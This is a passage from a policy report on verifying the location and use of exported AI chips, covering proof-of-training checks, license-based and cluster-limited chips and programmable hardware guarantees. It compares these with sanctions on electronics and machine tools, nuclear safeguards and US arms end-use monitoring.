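H is the hash function, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later declares a dataset that differs by a single character, the seed, starting weights and data order all change.

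During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The verifier receives these along with the data and the program, recalculates the seed, and checks that each checkpoint fits the data supposedly used just before it. The check works because a language model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. The verifier subtracts the model's error on a given item from its average error on text it has never seen, and the difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that item. Checking the seed and 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training.

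The verifier can also retrain a few segments from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips differ slightly in how they round and add numbers, so the verifier has to allow a small difference. In an earlier version of the idea, called proof of learning, the permitted difference was about a hundredth of the typical gap between two separately trained models, according to cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021). Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have since worked on controlling the hardware differences themselves in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

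A developer who trained a model on missile test reports but declared customer service chats would have to forge a training record that passes three checks. The hashes of the chats would have to produce the model's actual starting weights, each checkpoint would have to show that the model had recently memorized the right chats, and retraining on the chats would have to lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues know of no efficient way to construct such a forgery.

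Smaller false claims about training are harder to detect. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of 18 segments. The memory test missed it, because a verifier cannot test for text it does not have. The weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the addition. But a verifier who retrained three segments at random would have had only a one-in-six chance of picking it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. A company might need no more than that to adapt a general model to military work.

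The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those attempts do not exist before training and so cannot be hashed in advance. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, the model PLA units asked for, so the method could not have verified that step.

The method needs no new hardware, so it could cover chips already sold if the developer fixes the seed before training and keeps the records. The verifier has to see the data and weights and own suitable chips. The verifier also would not learn about a second model that the developer did not declare, which is why Shavit's system needs the snapshots.

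A full cryptographic proof could remove the need to show anyone the data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, proposes a protocol in which an auditor confirms that every training step was correct without seeing the records. But the protocol handles only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model. Choi and colleagues judged such proofs too slow to be practical for large models.

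### Chips that need a license to keep running

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers instead propose a security module on each chip that would block it from working without an up-to-date operating license. The license is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version in which each license unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip stops or slows down. A license for 10^21 operations would last a busy H100 about a month.

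The license has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The owner cannot forge a renewal without the issuer's secret key.

Licenses that must be renewed would let BIS act on chips that have already been exported, which it cannot do today. BIS took 17 months after the inspection of Megaspeed to put the company on the Entity List, and with such licenses it could have withheld renewals in the meantime. But because a license is a file, a front company in Malaysia could request renewals for chips that were in Shenzhen and email the files there. The issuer would need a reason to refuse, such as a failed signal-delay check or an inspection that found replicas, so licensing makes detection more useful but does not replace it.

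A basic version might not need new chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a firmware update could enable existing chips to support licensing within a year if they accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, prevent a return to older versions, and have secure memory, all of which are common security features. But someone has to install the update, and buyers of smuggled chips would keep their current firmware.

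A skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might also get around it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how briefly disturbing the power supply just as a chip checks the firmware's signature can make the chip accept fake firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking the license separately, so that defeating one would achieve little.

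Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could add adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. They suggested that the Commerce Department reward this work with easier access to export markets. Nvidia still says its chips contain no kill switches, so it has evidently not adopted operating licenses.

### Chips limited to small clusters

A control could also let a chip run freely but prevent it from joining a large group. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND, a research organization, proposed this "fixed set" approach as a way to exempt some chips from export restrictions. The chips in a set could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside it.

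A set of 64 H800s would need about five years to repeat V3's training. The limit therefore makes large training runs impractical without anyone monitoring the chips. Like TPP, the limit is a property of the hardware, so a laboratory could test it before the chips leave the United States.

The outside connection has to be very slow, however, because Rahman's simulation suggests that developers could split a large run among many small sites. Tampering is a risk too, since removing the limit would give the owner an ordinary AI chip. Chips already sold have no such limit, and adding one would need their owners' cooperation.

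The limit would not prevent the eight-chip jobs in many of the PLA's purchasing notices, because a useful set would have to include at least eight chips. Petrie and colleagues see little point in restricting computing on that scale anyway.

### Programmable guarantees

The most ambitious design is what Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that can read everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" issues signed receipts for the chip's work. If three devices contribute to a model, their receipts can be added together, and the owner can prove that the total was below a limit without revealing the model or the exact total.

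Receipts can also show that a computation did not happen. If they account for all the time on every chip in a data center, and none of them belongs to a large training run, the chips had no time left for one. This is like an audit of chip-hours, except that the hardware certifies the contents of each entry.

The design depends on who holds the keys. The key that signs receipts stays inside the enclosure, which wipes it if anyone breaks in. The enclosure could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Other keys authorize changes to the rules, and these could belong to the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states. If one state's signature is enough, a buyer needs only one friendly government to loosen the rules. If every state must sign, any of them can block an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless it receives an update every three months,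 say. Under that rule, one state's refusal to sign could shut down everybody's chips. Requiring a majority of states to sign would reduce both risks.

The original proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), was even stricter and required that nobody, however sophisticated, be able to bypass the check without ruining the chip. Petrie and colleagues now consider that degree of trust implausible for a new technology. They expect early versions to need occasional inspections and a register of owners and locations, both of which BIS already struggles to provide.

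Some parts of a flexHEG exist. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that measures a chip's power use, and IBM and a company called Private Machines sell devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware. But those enclosures protect processors that give off much less heat than an AI chip. Nvidia's "confidential computing" can attest to the software on a GPU, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. There is no public report of a complete flexHEG on a commercial AI chip.

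Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their estimates make that look unlikely if it has to be built into the chip. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. A faster option is to replace a server's network card with one that acts as the guarantee processor. This could cover chips already sold, if their owners allowed it, but an attacker could disconnect the card more easily than a processor built into the chip.

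### Combining several checks

If a cheat must defeat several safeguards, none of them has to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chip, two use equipment attached from outside, and three rely on people.

Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent March running a translation model. The chips would certify which program they loaded. A device on the network cables would record what went in and out, and a verifier would rerun a sample of the work to see whether the outputs match. Power readings could reveal computation that the company left out. Inspectors would interview the staff, and a whistleblower program would reward anyone who reported a lie. If three of these checks each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would expose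 it about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.5^3).

It is hard to make these proofs independent of the chip being checked. A stolen chip key would defeat every check that relies on the chip's signature, so there is good reason to keep some equipment outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording a cluster's inputs and outputs even when the two sides share no processor that they both trust. Installers could add such equipment to chips already in use, but only where the owner lets them in. The paper does not address which workloads a rule should allow, or whether a declared workload complies.

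### Whether a proof can reach the purpose

For export controls, the most important step is identifying what a computation was for. A sound proof can establish that a declared program ran, that a model was trained on certain data, or that a cluster stayed below a limit. It can reveal a military purpose only if that purpose is detectable from the program or the data.

A change in end use sometimes shows in the input files, as when an engineering institute switches from simulating a bridge to simulating a warhead. But an inspector would have to see at least a sample of those files, which privacy-preserving designs try to avoid. A receipt that reported only the type of work would be the same before and after the switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an owner could prove that its chips did no AI work for a month, but a weapons laboratory that spent the month simulating warheads could truthfully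 prove the same thing.

In other cases, the calculation does not show its purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that searching a computer system for weaknesses is the same calculation whether the user means to repair or exploit them. They acknowledge that a chip cannot detect a user's intent or identify who benefits from its work. Even a flawless proof of V3's training would not have revealed the model's later military use.

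For that case, Petrie and colleagues propose using a flexHEG to encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on approved devices. A state could then show that its civilian models were running only in known civilian data centers. This would require checking which machines hold the model instead of what it is used for, which cannot be determined. The encryption would probably have kept V3 off the PLA's own servers, but DeepSeek would have had to stop publishing its weights, which was central to its strategy. The operator of an approved data center could also unknowingly serve a military customer, so someone would still have to check the customers.

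Checks that rely on people may come closest to revealing a purpose, because the institute's engineers know why they changed the shape in their simulation. But they would face serious legal risk if they told a foreign inspector about weapons work.

### Who controls the hardware

Many governments would object to chips that a foreign power could restrict or switch off. If a hospital in Kuala Lumpur needed a monthly license from Washington to run its servers, a trade dispute unrelated to military use could shut them down. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling computing could be badly abused, and that states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, examines only their technical feasibility and does not address sovereignty.

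The main reply is that nobody would have to trust the hardware without checking it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and code, requiring several major states to approve any rule, and letting each side dismantle random samples and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne add that a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. States could also limit the system to verifying claims, so that it could not stop a chip. Or they could guarantee that certain uses, such as small clusters, would always be allowed, although a mistake in a permanent guarantee would be very hard to correct.

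An open design is a good answer to the fear of a hidden switch, but it does not prove that a particular chip was made to that design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed and finds that none gives enough protection alone. Each side would therefore need access to the other's suppliers as well as its chips.

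Joint control also suits a treaty much better than it suits the current export controls. The United States restricts sales to China on its own authority, and sharing the keys would give the Chinese government a say over those restrictions. If Washington kept all the keys, buyers would have good reason to choose other suppliers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even a state that joined an agreement could gradually leave it by making chips without guarantee processors, and China already makes its own AI chips.

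## Experience with other dual-use goods

Few of the proposed verification methods for chips have been tested against someone determined to cheat, but governments and manufacturers have decades of experience tracking other goods after sale, including electronics, machine tools and nuclear material. Exported weapons are not dual-use, but American officials have visited buyers for years to check on them, and have found it much easier to see where a weapon is than how its owner uses it.

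### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed on a list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia wants for its weapons programs. BIS publishes the list by customs code, so a bank or freight company can spot a suspicious shipment without understanding the product. The list has integrated circuits at the top and machine tools at the bottom.

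The best evidence that dual-use goods end up in weapons comes from parts found inside them. By August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). One, which the agency says came from a cruise missile, was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that runs AI in robots and cameras. It is much slower than an H100, but finding it inside a missile leaves little doubt about its end use.

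These counts don't measure how much Russia buys. The intelligence agency's figure works out to about 29 components per weapons system. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026) reports 35,000 foreign components in the roughly 6,400 drones and missiles that Russia fired at the Kyiv region in six months, or fewer than six each. The two figures presumably measure different things.

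Trade data are a better guide to quantity. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods had fallen by more than half. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent. Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers of processors and some other integrated circuits, which could mean that Western-made chips were still reaching Russia by a new route. The data come from exporting countries, some of which have reason to hide sales to Russia, so the true fall may be smaller.

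Chinese suppliers also charged Russia about four times what their other customers paid in 2025. A Bank of Finland study found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, against 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). The fourfold price and the 87 percent rise are compatible because Russia was already paying a premium in 2021. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer. The price per bearing therefore roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02).

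Tighter checks have had mixed results. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium, but The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that imports of industrial machinery through third countries collapsed in 2024 after rising in 2023. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the threat worked. *A game of cat and mouse*, a report by the Warsaw think tank OSW, found that governments outside the sanctions coalition typically acted against suspicious trade only under outside pressure.

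Ukraine has given governments hundreds of serial numbers from parts found in wreckage so that manufacturers can trace the buyers. As a result, a Dutch company's parts disappeared from Russia's Shahed attack drones, but Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* reports that other suppliers' parts replaced them.

A manufacturer can track an AI chip more easily than a part that costs a few dollars and sells by the million. But an AI chip normally stays in a data center, so no one recovers it from a battlefield. Its serial number helps only if someone inspects the server or leaks a document, as happened with the Gigabyte system in Shanghai.

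### Machine tools that lock when moved

A computer-controlled machine tool can cut parts for a car or a missile, and it remains useful for decades. Some manufacturers therefore fit sensors that disable a machine if somebody moves it. *Displacement Detector and Machine Having Displacement Detector* (2008), a patent application, describes a detector that uses a gyroscope fixed to the machine and registers a move if the machine rotates by more than a set angle. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that strong vibration can also trigger a lock.

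The owner of a machine made by the Japanese company Mazak needs a new passcode from the manufacturer to restart it. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter procedure. The company registers the GPS position where the customer will install the machine and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading on site and unlocks the machine only if the reading matches the registered position.

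Manufacturers adopted these locks because they could not control the second-hand market. Exported equipment could end up in a weapons program. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites, found a precision device made by the measuring-equipment company Mitutoyo in Libya's former nuclear weapons program, according to NTI, an American nonprofit. The case involved devices that Mitutoyo had sent to Malaysia through Singapore, a route that chip smugglers would use two decades later. Vernyi reports in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* that Mazak expected some customers to worry about resale value but fitted the locks anyway. Chip buyers might also worry about resale value.

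Machine tools still reach users who are barred from buying them. Japan's economy ministry found that more than 300 machines made by Tsugami went missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. Investigators have traced about 30 of them to Russia, according to Prots in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*. Nobody can disable those machines remotely. Evidently, either they had no working relocation lock or somebody bypassed it.

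The missing machines equal about 0.3 percent of the 100,000 Tsugami lathes in China, and they may be a small part of the trade. *“Lost” Machines* (2025), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, found that Russia imported more than $62 million of Tsugami lathes and parts in 2024, up from $2 million to $3 million a year before the war. When StateWatch's journalists posed as Russian buyers, a Chinese dealer eventually declined to supply Japanese-made lathes but offered ones from Tsugami's Chinese factory. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, machine tools and their parts are the only category on the shared list in which Russia's imports have risen since the controls began.

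A relocation lock also cannot prevent the misuse of a machine that stays with its first buyer. Ukrainian intelligence identified about 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) estimates that more than 80 percent of them had probably arrived before the 2022 invasion, when manufacturers often assumed that Russian customers would use them for civilian work. It also reports that former employees of DMG Mori's Russian companies had sold 122 pieces of equipment without management's approval. Relocation locks offer little protection against manufacturers' staff who can open them. No public count compares how often locked and unlocked machines reach barred users, so it is hard to say how much the locks help.

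A lock could be cheaper to administer for chips, because one engineer could activate thousands of chips in a single visit to a data center. But a motion sensor would be a poor trigger, because an H100 is small enough to carry by hand and a data center may have good reasons to move its servers. The region locking that Brass and Aarne discuss would suit chips better.

### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

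Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that none of it has gone missing. At a reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, they have to measure the material and calculate

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Records of nuclear material rarely match inspectors' measurements exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel and can measure it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers, which show whether anybody has opened them between visits, and install cameras where material could leave. Chips, by contrast, come in whole units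 with serial numbers, so measurement error can't hide a small shortage.

Iraq's nuclear program showed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the center and constructing a larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya. The inspectors normally saw only agreed points where Iraq had declared material. They uncovered the enrichment work after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access and they could also use intelligence and a defector's information.

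The IAEA then changed its methods. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country also declares related research, uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces. The IAEA now assesses each country as a whole, comparing its declarations with satellite images, trade information and inspection results.

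Surface samples are effective because enrichment leaves tiny particles that are very hard to remove. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated it before they took samples. A laboratory that simulates a warhead on an H100 and then deletes the files leaves no comparable trace on the chip or the surfaces around it.

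Chips also differ from nuclear material in the smallest amount that matters. A country needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and producing that much takes a large, conspicuous plant. A large AI data center is also conspicuous, but some military jobs need only a single server, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

### US checks on exported arms

The State Department has monitored commercial arms sales through its Blue Lantern program since 1990. Officials check some buyers before they approve a license and others after shipment. In fiscal year 2025 they began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, 27 percent of them with an unfavorable result, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS's rate is almost 20 percent, but both agencies pick risky cases to check.

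An unfavorable result seldom means that an official saw misuse. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases). Other reasons included unfavorable information about the foreign company (29), failure to confirm an order or delivery (20) and failure to confirm that the company existed (9). Use of the goods for a prohibited purpose was not among the leading reasons.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers arms that the US government provides to other governments. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes two levels of monitoring. Officials must make at least one routine check of an American item in each country every quarter, usually during a visit made for another purpose. For more sensitive items, such as some missiles and night-vision devices, they inventory the items by serial number and assess the security of the storage site every year.

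Even cooperative buyers can be hard to monitor during a war. By June 2023, American and Ukrainian officials were behind on required inventories for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored arms sent to Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Noury (2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for 44 percent of such items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza.

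Even full records would not have shown how anyone used the arms. Federal law says the Golden Sentry program should, as far as practicable, provide reasonable assurance about use. But GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that Defense Department officials said they had designed it to check custody and security. According to the report, the department replied that its staff were unlikely to observe misuse because they did not watch the equipment in operation during visits. GAO asked for an evaluation of whether the program gave enough assurance about use. By December 2025 the Defense Department was still working with the State Department on a study.

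Misuse of weapons often comes to light. The Guatemalan government used donated American Jeeps to intimidate US embassy officials, who saw the misuse themselves. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations of arms agreements, 12 of which the government had learned of from news reports or social media. But detecting misuse is of limited value if nobody is responsible for following it up. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed most of the others against the reporting rules.

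Outsiders are less likely to notice the misuse of AI chips than the misuse of vehicles, because a neighbor can see an army vehicle in the wrong place but can't see what program a server is running.

### Which lessons carry over

The table compares the four cases with AI chips.

| Goods | Number of items | Ease of hiding | Does use consume them? | Does the buyer accept inspection? | Does misuse leave a trace? |
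|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electronics | Billions | Very easy | Usually, in a missile or attack drone | Rarely | Yes, in wreckage |
| Machine tools | Hundreds of thousands from Tsugami alone | Hard to move secretly, easy to keep in a factory | No | Sometimes, by contract | Little, unless somebody sees the factory |
| Nuclear material | Kilograms to tonnes, not always separate items | Hard at declared sites, easier at secret ones | Reactor fuel is used up over years | Yes, under treaties | Yes, radiation and particles |
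| Exported arms | From a few aircraft to millions of munitions | Depends on size | Munitions are, vehicles are not | Usually, as a condition of sale | Often, through witnesses or wreckage |
| AI chips | Tens of millions | Easy in transit, hard in a large running cluster | No | Only if a license or contract requires it | Very little beyond computer records |

The Russian case suggests that controls can make goods scarcer and more expensive without keeping them out of weapons. Each missile needs few components, so Russia can keep building missiles even if its total imports halve. Similarly, a military unit that needs only one AI server could probably still get one despite controls.

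AI chips are easier to track than ordinary electronics because they are few, expensive and power-hungry, so a registry of serial numbers is more realistic. The Chip Security Act would build on that advantage. But a registry covers only declared chips, and Iraq's undeclared nuclear program showed the limits of monitoring only what is declared. To find undeclared chips, governments would need the kind of information the IAEA uses to assess a whole country, such as customs records, power consumption, satellite images and estimates of domestic production.

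Buyers' consent to inspections is harder to secure for chips than for weapons. Governments that buy American weapons want spare parts and future sales, and the Defense Department says it relies partly on that interest. A cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next chip has a similar interest, but a front company does not. Inspections in China would also need the Chinese government's consent.

The purchasing notices and patents of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) are the closest equivalent to missile wreckage as evidence of how AI chips are used. Unlike Russia, which can't stop Ukraine from collecting wreckage, the PLA can cut off some of this evidence by no longer publishing the notices.
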